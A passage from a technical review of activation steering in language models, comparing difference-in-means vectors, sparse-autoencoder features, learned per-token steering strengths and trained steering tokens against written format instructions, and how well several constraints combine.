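Bigoulaeva and colleagues propose that the summary selects which later parts of the model process the query. In the 1B models, they traced how information travels from each token to the answer by following the strongest attention links. At the end of the instruction, different tasks used similar attention heads in the early layers and different ones later. They conclude that base models already form such summaries, but that tuning is needed for the summaries to select the right later steps. The tracing observes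 a run without changing it, so it is weaker causal evidence than the patching.

That conclusion seems to conflict with the Gemma 2 transfer results, where base models could already act on directions from tuned models. The two findings are compatible if base models contain the later steps but a written instruction doesn't activate them strongly enough. The findings could also differ because choosing between opposites and comparatives is a different kind of task from switching to lowercase.

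The flying task gives another reason to doubt that reading only one token is enough. Its instruction is "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." More of the strong paths to the answer began at the first full stop than at any other token examined, including the end of the instruction. The second sentence is the closest that the main tasks come to a format constraint, so when a prompt contains both a task and a constraint, the model may store them at different tokens.

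### Splitting a vector into features

Difference-in-means gives one direction without showing what it consists of. Sparse autoencoder features are easier to interpret, because people can label some of them by looking at the texts that activate them. *SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of these features for steering.

He et al. found that a vector made from one phrasing of an instruction barely worked for a rephrased version, which suggests that such a vector mostly contains the wording. They therefore wrote six versions of each instruction, in several grammatical forms and languages, and looked for features that responded to all of them. The instructions were to include a keyword, summarise a text, or translate it into English, French or Chinese. The models were Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

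A feature's score for an instruction is the share of 800 inputs for which the feature is inactive without the instruction and active with it. A feature that switches on in 720 of the 800 cases scores 0.9. Steering uses the 15 features with the highest scores. Each feature's direction is multiplied by its average activation on prompts with the instruction, and all 15 results are added at the last token.

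An ordinary instruction vector, computed by difference-in-means, includes every consistent change, whatever its cause. The sum leaves out some of these changes, because the feature score excludes features that were already active, even if they rise from 1 to 10, and features that the instruction switches off. This may remove the effects of irrelevant wording, but it may also remove part of what makes the instruction work.

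Many of the chosen features are easy to interpret. For "Translate the sentence to French" in Gemma 2 2B, one feature responds to texts about translation and languages, and the 13th favours French words such as "bienfaits". The 14th favours words such as "here" and "below", and the 15th favours programming names such as "CloseOperation". Neither set has an obvious connection to French. He et al. still use 15 features by default, arguing that no single feature is enough.

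In a comparison of instruction positions, 23 percent of answers followed the instruction exactly when it came after the text, and 14 percent when it came before. Under a looser score, which also accepts answers that show an understanding of the instruction without fully meeting it, the figures were 64 and 47 percent. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, so these figures can't be compared with IFEval scores. The gap between the strict and loose scores resembles the result for JSON in Phi-3 Mini, where steering moved the output towards the format without fully producing it.

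#### One feature or many?

Xie argues that sets like these contain irrelevant features and steers with one feature at a time instead. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Xie looked for features that were among the most active with an instruction but not without it. The table gives the percentage of answers that met the constraint:

| Method | JSON | All lowercase |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector | 97.6 | 95.6 |
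| Best single feature | 43.9 | 92.2 |
| Next-best single feature | 25.6 | 91.1 |

A single feature did almost as well as the whole vector for lowercase but less than half as well for JSON, which suggests that the JSON vector combines several useful parts. A third JSON feature scored 0 percent.

The features' labels were a poor guide to their effects. All three JSON features had JSON-related labels, but one failed completely. The two lowercase features had labels that seemed to concern audio and punctuation, yet both worked. Xie recommends treating such labels as supplementary evidence. An automatic label describes the texts that activate a feature, and the feature may do something different when a researcher adds it.

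Xie also tested whether the JSON vector only supplies a good first word. Every answer steered with it began with "fastjson", the name of a software library. When Xie removed the vector and put that word in the prompt, accuracy was lower than the 97.6 percent reached with the vector. Adding the word "JSON" to the prompt gave 67.1 percent. The vector therefore seems to carry more than an opening token, at least in this model. An answer that begins with "fastjson" isn't strictly valid JSON, so the accuracy check presumably ignores that word.

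### Separating obedience from the instruction

Instruction vectors come from comparing prompts with and without an instruction. In *Do LLMs Internally "Know" When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) instead compared prompts that all contained an instruction, looking for a direction that separates cases where the model went on to follow it from cases where it failed.

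Comparing prompts with and without an instruction can give a very different direction from comparing successes with failures at following it. Suppose one number in the activation records whether the prompt includes an instruction to use JSON, and another records whether the model is on course to comply. Without the instruction, the activation is (0, 0). With it, the activation is (4, 3) when the model complies and (4, 1) when it doesn't. If the model complies half the time, the average with the instruction is (4, 2), so the first comparison gives the vector (4, 2). The second gives (0, 2), which has no component for the JSON instruction. Adding this second vector could help a model follow a written instruction to use JSON, but it couldn't specify the format if the instruction were missing.

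Heo and colleagues found a direction that predicted whether models would follow instructions on new tasks. It did not predict this for new types of instruction, which counts against a single direction for obedience in general. Moving activations along the direction made the models follow instructions more often than random changes did, without lowering the quality of the answers. The direction was more closely related to how a prompt was phrased than to how difficult the task or instruction was, so it may partly measure whether the wording suits the model.

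## Why does a fixed vector do less than the written instruction?

A fixed vector applies the average of the changes that a written instruction makes to a model's activations. Those changes vary between requests, because one user wants two sections and another wants six, and within an answer, because the instruction matters more at some words than at others. Averaging loses both kinds of variation. Researchers have recovered much of the variation within an answer by learning how strongly to steer each token, but they have not recovered the number of sections requested.

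### What averaging does to an argument

Imagine that one number in the activations records whether the prompt asks for sections, and three others record whether it mentions two, three or six of them. The differences for three pairs of prompts, and their average, might then be:

| Instruction | Sections | Two | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use 2 sections | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Use 3 sections | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
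| Use 6 sections | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average keeps the whole push towards sections but pushes equally towards two, three and six. Steering with it might make the model divide its answer into sections, but the model would choose the right number only by chance. A larger weight doesn't help, because it increases the push towards all three numbers by the same amount.

The model might instead represent the number on a single scale, so that the differences are (6, 2), (6, 3) and (6, 6). Their average is about (6, 3.7). This vector contains a number, but that number is the same for every user and depends on which examples the researcher averaged.

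Closing phrases are harder still, because "Hope you agree with me" and "Is there anything else I can help you with?" have no useful midpoint. If each of 450 pairs named a different phrase, the average would keep 1/450 of what was specific to each one. At best, the resulting vector would make the model tend to end with some remark. Stolfo and colleagues give the same explanation for their poor results on this instruction.

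A separate vector for each value would avoid this loss. Stolfo and colleagues make such vectors for keywords and for exact numbers of sentences, but not for closing phrases, where the vector would also have to produce several words in the right order at the right moment.

Missing arguments can't explain why steering failed for JSON or for titles in double angular brackets, because neither instruction takes an argument. For those, it helps to look at how a written instruction affects the activations while the model answers.

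### Treating the instruction as steering

Heyman and Vandeputte treat a written instruction as a form of steering that the model carries out itself. They measure it as follows:

1. They give the model a request with the instruction and save its answer.
2. They run the model on the same request and instruction, followed by that answer, and record the activations at every token of the answer.
3. They run it on the request without the instruction, followed by the same answer, and record the activations again.
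4. They subtract the second set of activations from the first, token by token.

Both runs contain the same answer, so differences in the answer's wording can't cause the difference in activations. Δᵢ is the difference at the i-th token, so adding it to the activation without the instruction gives the activation with it. A perfect replacement for the instruction at that layer therefore always exists, but it consists of a different vector for every token of every answer, and computing it requires the instruction. A steering method has to replace all these vectors with something simpler.

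Heyman and Vandeputte show that a single constant vector would be enough under two assumptions:

- All the differences lie along one direction z, so that Δᵢ = cᵢz for some number cᵢ.
- The differences have the same strength at every token, so that cᵢ is always the same number c.

Together these assumptions give Δᵢ = cz at every token, which is ordinary steering with a fixed vector. Suppose an answer has four tokens with the differences (6, 8), (0, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 0). These all lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8), as the first assumption requires, but their strengths are 10, 0, 5 and 0, which violates the second. A fixed vector with the average strength of 3.75 would push the first token much too weakly, and would also push the second and fourth, which the instruction doesn't change.

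Equation 2 also changes the weight from token to token, but it brings every token to the same projection. If all four tokens start with a projection of 1, the instruction changes their projections to 11, 1, 6 and 1, whereas equation 2 with a target of 6 would move all four to 6. Heyman and Vandeputte accept that using the same projection for every token may help prevent oversteering, but doing so removes the variation they want to reproduce.

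#### How much the strength varies

Heyman and Vandeputte tested the second assumption by measuring the strength of the differences at layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B, in answers to prompts that called for sycophancy. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. Its effect was largest at sentence boundaries and where the answer could become either sycophantic or neutral. They saw similar variation for other traits and in two other models. The variation also depended on the layer, with some layers adding almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question.

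These measurements clearly show that the strength of an instruction's effect varies over a response, but they all come from personality traits. Heyman and Vandeputte do not plot the same measurements for format instructions. A ban on commas would probably matter most where a comma is likely, and an instruction to end with a given phrase would probably matter most near the end. An instruction to write in lowercase might have a more even effect, which would help explain why fixed vectors do so well on it, but this is a guess.

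#### Why attention produces uneven effects

A written instruction would be expected to affect some tokens of an answer more than others, because they receive information about it only through attention, and each token attends to it to a different degree. Suppose an attention head's value is 10 for the instruction and 0 for everything else. A token with half its attention on the instruction receives 5, and one with 1 percent receives 0.1, whereas a fixed vector adds the same amount to both.

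Zhu and Zhu proved that steering the activation of one existing token can have exactly the same effect on an attention head's output as adding one token to the prompt. The proof holds the other activations fixed and requires a condition on the head's weights. However, it constructs the change for one particular later token. The same change works for other tokens if their queries, the lists of numbers that determine what they attend to, differ from that token's query only in certain directions. For the rest there is an error, and its upper limit grows in proportion to the query's distance from the set of queries for which the change works exactly.

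A longer prompt is generally harder for steering to match, because the steering has to reproduce the effect of more tokens at once. Zhu and Zhu found that errors in OLMo 3 7B tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens, so "Ensure that the output is valid JSON" should be harder to replace than a one-word prompt. Errors also tended to increase when more tokens were steered with the same vector, so repeating a vector throughout the answer doesn't bring it closer to the instruction's effect. The mathematics covers only attention outputs at a single layer, and a model's output could still satisfy the constraint when the match is poor.

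#### The best constant may still be poor

Averaging differences in activations has a mathematical justification. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier proof that a prompt affects a transformer block in the same way as a small change to the block's weights, with a different change for each token. It then looks for one vector to stand in for all the token-specific ones. The mean is the vector with the smallest total squared error.

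Even the best constant strength can leave a large error. In the four-token example, the total squared error is 10² + 5² = 125 without steering and 68.75 with the best constant strength, 3.75, so 55 percent of the error remains. Stolfo and colleagues take their average only at the last token of the prompt, so their vector may not be the best constant for the answer that follows.

### Learning how strongly to steer each token

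Heyman and Vandeputte keep the assumption of a single direction but drop that of equal strength. In its place they assume that the right strength at a token can be calculated from the token's own activation before steering. This is plausible because that activation also determines how much the token attends to the instruction. They call the result a prompt steering replacement model. If A is the activation, the steered activation is

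A + α · max(0, w·A + b) · z

where z is the direction, w and b determine the strength at each token, and α is an overall strength that the researcher can adjust. Training sets z, w and b separately for each instruction and leaves the language model's own weights unchanged.

With w = (0.5, −1), b = 1 and α = 1, the strength for the activation (4, 1) is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, so the method adds 2z. For (1, 3), the sum is 0.5 − 3 + 1 = −1.5, which is negative, so the method adds nothing. The method can therefore leave a token's activation unchanged, which a constant vector can't do.

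One version steers a single layer. Even if its assumptions hold, it can fully replace an instruction only when the instruction has no further direct effect in later layers. Another version uses a separate z, w and b at each layer and adjusts activations already changed by steering at earlier layers, so it is a better candidate for instructions that act through several layers together.

The researchers also train each version in two ways. The first method minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and those that the written instruction produces, at the steered layer and all later ones. The second gives the model a request without the instruction and adjusts the steering until an answer that follows the instruction becomes likely, whether or not the activations resemble those the instruction produces. Both methods use answers that the model wrote when it had the instruction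 and followed it.

#### Results on format instructions

The table shows the percentage of format instructions that each model followed. Apart from the last row, none of the prompts contains the instruction.

| Method | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method (rerun) | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 |
| One layer, constant, trained on answers | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
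| One layer, learned strength, trained on activations | 29.3 | 39.0 | 22.3 | 47.5 |
| One layer, learned strength, trained on answers | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| All layers, constant, trained on answers | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| All layers, learned strength, trained on activations | 48.8 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 71.3 |
| All layers, learned strength, trained on answers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
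| Written instruction | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

With learned strengths and training on answers, steering one layer reproduces between 74 and 102 percent of the written instruction's effect, depending on the model. The original method reproduced between 24 and 51 percent. Some of this improvement is unrelated to timing, because the original method left the model unsteered when its search found no usable layer. Heyman and Vandeputte steered for every instruction, apparently using a middle layer in those cases.

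The fairest test of timing compares a constant vector with learned strengths at the same layer and with the same kind of training. Learning the strengths adds 44 to 53 points in every model. But this constant vector is the baseline that barely changed Phi-3 Mini's accuracy, and it did little more in the two Gemma models. The coherence of their answers was also close to the unsteered level, so the vector may have been too weak. Heyman and Vandeputte fixed α at 1 for this benchmark without trying larger values, so the comparison may exaggerate the importance of timing.

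Constant vectors did much better when one was added at every layer, and in Mistral 7B they beat both learned strengths and the written instruction. The sycophancy experiments may explain why. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far the steered activations were from those under the instruction. At the steered layer, a constant vector left them further away than no steering did. In later layers they moved closer, and by layer 26 the vector's effect had begun to vary across tokens as the instruction's does. The later layers seem to correct some of the mismatch in strength, so a fixed vector can still be useful even though the instruction's effect is stronger on some tokens than others.

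#### Instructions without arguments

Learned strengths can't supply a missing number or phrase either. Without the five types of instruction that take an argument, the versions trained on answers score as follows:

| Method | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 69.7 | 60.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| All layers | 78.8 | 77.6 | 68.7 | 78.1 |
| Written instruction | 67.6 | 67.8 | 63.4 | 85.4 |

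Steering one layer now beats the written instruction in two models, and steering all layers beats it in three. Gemma 2 9B still does better with the instruction.

Removing the five types of instruction that take arguments raises the all-layer steering scores by 6 to 10 points. The scores for written instructions change by less than 2 points in three models and fall by 5 in Phi-3 Mini. Learned steering therefore does worse on instructions with arguments than on the others, while written instructions do not. The 6 to 10 points give a rough idea of how much the missing arguments lower the steering scores in the full test.

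An imitation of an instruction can beat the original because the written instruction sometimes fails, while the imitation learns only from cases where it worked. This also helps explain why combining the two is so effective. With one steered layer and the instruction in the prompt, the models followed 89.8, 83.2, 85.5 and 93.1 percent of all the format instructions, in the order of the table. In each model, steering removed roughly half to two thirds of the failures that remained with the instruction alone.

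A written instruction can also be weak because it conflicts with a model's habits. In Zhu and Zhu's tests on maths problems, prompting worked well when the final answer had to be in a LaTeX box, but steering gave more control when it had to be in plain text. They suggest that the models tend to box their answers, which makes an instruction not to do so less effective. The steering vectors were ordinary averaged differences, so even a fixed vector can sometimes control the format better than a written instruction.

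Learned strengths did less well when other researchers tested them on concepts. Heyman and Vandeputte had run their own test on AxBench, a benchmark that steers models towards 500 concepts and combines the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance into a score from 0 to 2. Their all-layer version scored 1.120 in Gemma 2 9B, against 1.075 for prompting. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including both versions of the replacement model, on a wider range of side effects. They found no activation steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than their prompting baseline without causing more side effects, though trained interventions tended to offer a better balance than those computed without training. These results are about concepts, so they don't contradict the format results, but they are a reason not to assume that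 the advantage over prompting is general.

### Is one direction enough?

In all eight comparisons in the first results table, training on answers gave higher accuracy than training on activations. The difference was 0.6 points when steering all layers of Gemma 2 9B and 40.4 points when steering one layer of Mistral 7B. This suggests that one direction at each layer can't reproduce the effect of an instruction, because training on activations should work well if it could.

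For personality traits, the result was usually the reverse. In Llama 3.2 3B, one-layer steering reached an average trait score of 66.8 when trained on activations and 52.6 when trained on answers, both at the same coherence as prompting. This makes it less likely that training on activations is simply a poor method.

Heyman and Vandeputte found several format instructions for which training on activations hardly reduced the error. They conclude that one direction can't represent what these instructions do. JSON might be such a case, because it needs different characters at different points in the answer. If the instruction changes the activations by (5, 0) at the first token and by (0, 5) at the last, no single direction can account for more than half of the total squared change, even if its strength is optimized separately for each token.

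The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The problem could instead be how the strength is calculated. For example, a formula like w·A + b might be too simple to calculate from the activation whether a closing phrase is due. The training would then fail even if the first assumption were true.

Training on activations may also mostly reproduce changes that don't affect the answer. Suppose the instruction changes the activation by (8, 1), where the 8 only reflects the presence of an instruction and the 1 makes the model write in lowercase. A vector that reproduces only the 8 removes 98 percent of the squared error but has no effect on the text. Training on answers would favor the 1, which produces the lowercase text but accounts for less than 2 percent of the squared error.

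An instruction may change the activations in many directions, only one of which matters for obeying it. The one-layer method used a single direction for each instruction and still reached between 54.9 and 66.1 percent accuracy, which is good evidence that steering along one direction at suitable moments is enough for many format instructions. This result is compatible with a fixed vector's failure to reproduce everything the written instruction does. Measuring how much of the difference a single direction accounts for in each format would test the first assumption more directly.

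A natural extension is to allow several directions, which Heyman and Vandeputte suggest for future work. Mazzawi and colleagues go further by using a matrix. A matrix turns each activation into its own correction, so that both the strength and the direction can vary from token to token. They computed a vector and a matrix for every layer of Gemma 3 1B, adjusting them until the model without the instruction behaved internally like the model with it. The results, in percent, were:

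| Task | With the written instruction | With vectors and matrices only |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply numbers (accuracy) | 100 | 100 |
| Translate from French (accuracy) | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Name a country's capital (accuracy) | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Rewrite toxic sentences (toxicity remaining) | 6.7 | 6.2 |

Ten examples were enough for arithmetic. The method comes much closer to a full replacement than fixed vectors have on formats, though it doesn't always succeed, as the results on naming capitals show. These tasks have short answers, and none constrains format. The method can also become tied to the wording of its examples. When Mazzawi and colleagues used it to teach the model new key-value pairs, accuracy fell sharply on questions phrased differently from those in training. The method is also closer to editing the model than to adding a steering vector, since its matrices change the weights.

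### What a trained vector reveals about the instruction

A difference-in-means vector is computed from the instruction's effect on the activations, so its success is some evidence about how the instruction works. The success of a vector trained on answers is less clearly evidence of this, because it is trained on a request and an answer that follows the instruction, without using the model's activations when the instruction is present. A person could have written the answers, and in AxBench a more capable model wrote them.

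A vector trained to make the model obey may work in a way that has little to do with how the model normally follows instructions. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* describes earlier work that used no written instruction and trained one steering vector per layer by rewarding the model for good answers. The resulting models performed as well as models whose weights had all been trained. Adding trained vectors can thus be a light form of fine-tuning, and a high score on format instructions might show only that this kind of fine-tuning works.

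There is some evidence that training on answers recovers part of the instruction's real effect. In the sycophancy examples that Heyman and Vandeputte plot, the one-layer version trained on answers steered most strongly at about the same tokens as the written instruction did, although nothing in the training required this. They do not show a similar match for formats, where it would matter more because the two kinds of training give such different results.

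Training on activations is a better guide to what the instruction does, but even a close match doesn't identify the mechanism. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the all-layer version trained this way produced activations that, from layer 10 onwards, were closer to the prompted ones than the activations from equivalent instructions were to one another. Constant vectors at every layer also gave a good match, but the two methods had learned vectors that pointed in quite different directions. Heyman and Vandeputte explain that training adjusts all the layers together, so a vector in one layer may partly serve to prepare or correct the effect of another.

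#### Different vectors with the same effect

Different vectors can produce the same output, which is a more general reason for caution. If the later layers use only the sum of two numbers in the activation, then adding (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) has the same effect, and testing the model's answers can't show which one the instruction adds. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves a version of this for small steering strengths. In general, a researcher can add any direction that doesn't affect the output to a steering vector without changing what the vector does.

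One study used five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For each trait, the researchers made one vector by averaging activation differences and another from the direction in which the activations varied most. The two vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but steering with either one produced answers with similar trait scores.

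The similar scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because two vectors that both do nothing would also score similarly. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions. If one vector makes text more positive, its near-opposite should make it more negative, so it seems more likely that neither had much effect. Another test added random directions at right angles to the original vector and found little change, but most random directions probably do little in a space with thousands of dimensions. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on these experiments, and it applies to formats as much as to traits.

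A trained vector is still useful evidence. If it makes a model write JSON without being asked, the model can produce JSON in response to that kind of intervention, so a fixed vector did not fail because the model lacked the ability. To learn whether the written instruction works the same way, Heyman and Vandeputte recommend that future work keep the instruction in the prompt and replace its effect at one layer at a time. The rest of the model would then work as it normally does under the instruction, and a learned vector could not compensate for errors in other layers.

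## How well do several constraints combine?

Steering for two constraints at once seems possible, but there is little evidence. Stolfo and colleagues tried only two pairings in one model. In each pairing, steering made the model follow both constraints more often, but they didn't measure how much the two vectors interfered with each other. Researchers who summed several vectors at one layer mostly got poor results. In a much larger test from 2026, trained input tokens combined constraints far better than summed vectors did.

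In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues point out that N behaviours can form 2^N combinations. Training a separate model for every combination of 15 behaviours would take 32,768 models. If researchers could combine steering vectors simply by adding them, they would need only 15 vectors.

### What one vector does to another

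Suppose u₁ and u₂ are unit vectors for avoiding commas and for writing in lowercase, and their dot product is 0.5. Adding 4 units of u₂ raises the projection on u₁ by 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the lowercase vector also pushes the model to avoid commas. If the dot product is −0.5, the same addition lowers the projection on u₁ by 2 and partly cancels the effect of the comma vector. Adding one vector leaves the projection on the other unchanged only if their dot product is 0.

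Calculating each vector's weight separately misses the targets when the vectors are not orthogonal. If an activation projects to 1 on both directions and both targets are 5, Equation 2 gives each vector a weight of 4. With a dot product of 0.5, adding both vectors brings each projection to 1 + 4 + 2 = 7, which is above the target. With a dot product of −0.5, each projection reaches only 3.

At a single layer, the remedy is to solve for both weights together. If r is the dot product, the weights have to satisfy

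c₁ + r·c₂ = 4 and r·c₁ + c₂ = 4

For r = 0.5, both weights are 2.67, because 2.67 + 0.5 × 2.67 = 4. The table shows what happens for other values of r:

| Dot product | Projections with separate weights | Joint weights that reach 5 | Length of the combined push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 2.67 each | 4.6 |
| 0 | 5 | 4 each | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 3 | 8 each | 8.0 |
| −0.9 | 1.4 | 40 each | 17.9 |

When the directions are nearly opposite, as in the last row, joint weights can still bring both projections to their targets, but the combined push is more than four times as long as the push of 4 that one constraint would need alone. A push that large might well make the text incoherent. Joint weights also correct the projections at only one layer, and later layers may still respond badly to the combination.

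Instruction vectors may overlap because each may include a part that only reflects the presence of some constraint in the prompt. For example, if this shared part has length 3 and the part specific to each instruction has length 4, the two vectors could be (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4), with a cosine similarity of 9/25 = 0.36. Adding both vectors would add the shared part twice. Stolfo and colleagues don't report the dot products between their vectors, so it's unclear how much they overlapped.

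They add each vector at the layer they had already chosen for it, without solving for joint weights. If the later vector uses equation 2, this corrects some of the overlap, because the equation calculates the weight from an activation that the earlier vector has already changed. In the example with a dot product of 0.5, suppose the no-comma vector goes in first and the layers in between change nothing. It raises the no-comma projection to 5 and the lowercase projection to 3. The lowercase vector then gets a weight of 2 instead of 4, and the projections end at 6 and 5.

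When the two vectors have a dot product of −0.5, adding the later one reaches its target but pushes the earlier one's projection back below target. Adding the no-comma vector brings the no-comma projection to 5 and the lowercase projection to −1. The lowercase vector then gets a weight of 6, which raises its own projection to 5 and lowers the no-comma projection to 2. This drop may not matter much if the no-comma vector has already had its effect in the layers between the two additions.

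### Merging vectors or spreading them over layers

Stolfo and colleagues kept their vectors at separate layers because van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots had found that merging largely failed in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024). That study tested Llama 2 7B Chat on five traits: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, political sycophancy, wealth seeking and myopia (preferring a reward now to a better one later). The tests were multiple-choice questions, so none involved format or length.

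Van der Weij and colleagues made a vector for each of five traits by averaging activation differences over 500 questions. They then merged the five vectors in eight ways, using the sum or the mean, with equal weights or the weights that had worked best for each trait alone, and adding the result to the activations or subtracting it. At layer 15, only myopia changed substantially in the intended direction. Opposition to immigration tended to move in the wrong direction, and wealth seeking hardly changed. Some merged vectors made the model give the same answer to almost every question.

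Adding the vectors separately at layers 11 to 15 worked better. Myopia and wealth seeking changed about as much as they did when steered individually, while agreeableness and opposition to immigration changed less and less reliably. Sycophancy didn't change, but its vector had hardly any effect alone either. At moderate strengths, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

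This comparison was somewhat uneven. The sum and the mean of five vectors point in the same direction and differ only in strength, by a factor of five, so the eight recipes covered only a few directions, each at very few strengths. Van der Weij and colleagues tried 81 strengths between −2 and 2 for the separate layers, and a merged vector might also have done better at a strength they didn't try. They accept that other ways of combining the vectors could be more effective.

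The two arrangements are also fairly similar in effect. A vector added at layer 11 stays in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it, so by layer 15 the stream contains something close to the sum of all five vectors. Spreading them out mainly lets the layers in between process each vector before the next is added. The result is a reason to try separate layers first, but it doesn't show that merging must fail.

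Some methods steer a model without adding fixed vectors. Thoughtworks' *Steering smarter* describes K-Steering, which trains one classifier to recognise several attributes in a model's activations. While the model runs, K-Steering uses the classifier's gradient to find small changes to the activations that would move the output towards or away from the chosen attributes. Because the classifier isn't linear, these changes depend on the current activation. The change for one attribute can therefore differ when another is already present, unlike with a sum of fixed vectors.

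### Two constraints at once in Phi-3 Mini

Stolfo and colleagues tested two pairs of constraints, using only Phi-3 Mini. The first combined format with length and covered all 13 kinds of format instruction. The second combined lowercase with a ban on a particular word. They changed the lowercase vector's layer depending on the prompt, placing it before the word vector when the prompt had no written instructions and after it when the prompt had them.

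In both pairings, steering improved accuracy on both constraints, with and without the written instructions. The sizes of the gains appear only as points on a graph. Of the four comparisons, Stolfo and colleagues mark only lowercase with word exclusion, without written instructions, as a significant improvement.

The graph shows accuracy for each constraint separately, but someone who asks for a short answer in lowercase wants one answer that meets both constraints. If 60 percent of answers have the right format and 60 percent have the right length, anywhere from 20 to 60 percent could have both.

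The tests also compare steering with both vectors to no steering, rather than to steering with one vector. Suppose the lowercase vector raised accuracy from 0 to 70 percent alone, but only to 50 percent alongside the word vector. The graph would show a gain of 50 points, even though adding the word vector had lowered accuracy by 20 points. To measure interference, an experimenter would have to steer the same prompts with each vector alone and with both.

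Constraints can affect each other through the text as well. A short answer has fewer places for a comma but less room for the 15 highlighted passages that one IFEval instruction requires. Some of the changes in format accuracy may therefore come from the change in length and have little to do with how the vectors interact inside the model.

Vectors that don't interfere with each other can still give poor results together. In Heyman and Vandeputte's rerun, Phi-3 Mini followed 29 percent of format instructions when it had only the vector. If two such constraints succeeded independently, about 8 percent of answers would meet both, and about 2 percent would meet three. The lowercase constraint does much better than this average, which makes it a favourable choice for a test of combined steering.

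### Training tokens to combine

Radevski and colleagues use a stricter measure, the share of answers that meet every constraint. A program can check all 15 of their behaviours: five languages, four word-count ranges, three letter cases, and sentence counts between one and five. They test pairs and triples of behaviours from different categories, such as Spanish with lowercase and four sentences, on 1,000 prompts per combination.

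Their method trains a new input token for each behaviour. Like a steering vector, this steering token is a list of numbers, but it goes into the prompt after the request, so the model can attend to it while writing the answer. To train the token for Spanish, they run the same model on two versions of a request, one with a written instruction such as "Answer in Spanish" and one with the token in its place. Training adjusts only the token, until the model gives similar next-token probabilities throughout the answer in both cases. Each instruction has ten phrasings, which should keep the token from depending on any one of them.

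They then train one more token to join behaviours. The prompt now contains the request, the token for Spanish, the joining token, and the token for 10 to 50 words. The goal is for the model's probabilities to match those it gives when the prompt has both written instructions. The tokens for Spanish and length stay fixed at this stage, so only the joining token changes. A penalty keeps it roughly at right angles to them, so that it doesn't become a copy of a particular behaviour.

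Radevski and colleagues trained the joining token only on pairs of behaviours. They left out four behaviours that each had their own token: answering in German, using title case, writing 70 to 90 words, and writing three sentences. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3 8B's answers that met every constraint, averaged over the possible orders of the tokens or instructions. "New" combinations include at least one of the four behaviours left out of this training.

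| Method | Familiar pairs | New pairs | Triples of familiar behaviours | New triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed activation vectors | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Merged adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Steering tokens without a joining token | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Steering tokens with the joining token | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
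| Joining token and written instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

The joining token makes a large difference, especially for triples. Steering tokens do much worse than written instructions without it. With it, they do about as well as written instructions on familiar behaviours and 5 points better on new combinations. Putting the ordinary word "and" between the tokens helps less and reaches 47.1 percent on new triples.

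An adapter is a small set of extra weights. The researchers trained one for each behaviour on the same data as the steering tokens, so the data can't explain the difference in their scores. To merge adapters, they randomly dropped some of the entries, enlarged the rest to compensate, and averaged the results. The adapters' low scores on new combinations need careful interpretation. The adapters were never trained on any combination, so the ones that are new to the joining token are not especially new to them. Some of the drop must come from the four behaviours being harder, as it does for written instructions.

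#### How much is lost by combining?

Scores for single constraints help show whether combinations fail because the constraints interfere with each other or because control of each one is weak. Qwen3 8B followed a single written instruction 94.8 percent of the time for the familiar behaviours. If each constraint succeeded independently, pairs would reach about 90 percent and triples about 85 percent. The actual scores are 90.7 and 83.7 percent, so combining these instructions causes very few failures beyond those expected from each one alone. The steering tokens with the joining token give almost the same result.

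New triples seem to do worse than the same calculation predicts. The four behaviours left out of training averaged 81.6 percent as single written instructions, so triples should reach about 73 percent with one of these behaviours and 54 percent with three. The average over all new triples is 54.0 percent, although many of them presumably contain only one or two of the four. This check is rough because averages hide differences between individual behaviours, but it suggests that some of the constraints make each other harder to follow even when they are given as written instructions.

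#### Other models and the order of the constraints

Whether steering tokens beat written instructions depends on the model. On new triples, the tokens scored 5 to 7 points higher in three sizes of Qwen3, but slightly lower in Llama 3 8B (39.5 against 40.2 percent) and lower in OLMo 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Using both is safer because it beat written instructions alone in every model, raising Llama 3 8B to 52.9 percent, though in Qwen3 4B the tokens alone did even better.

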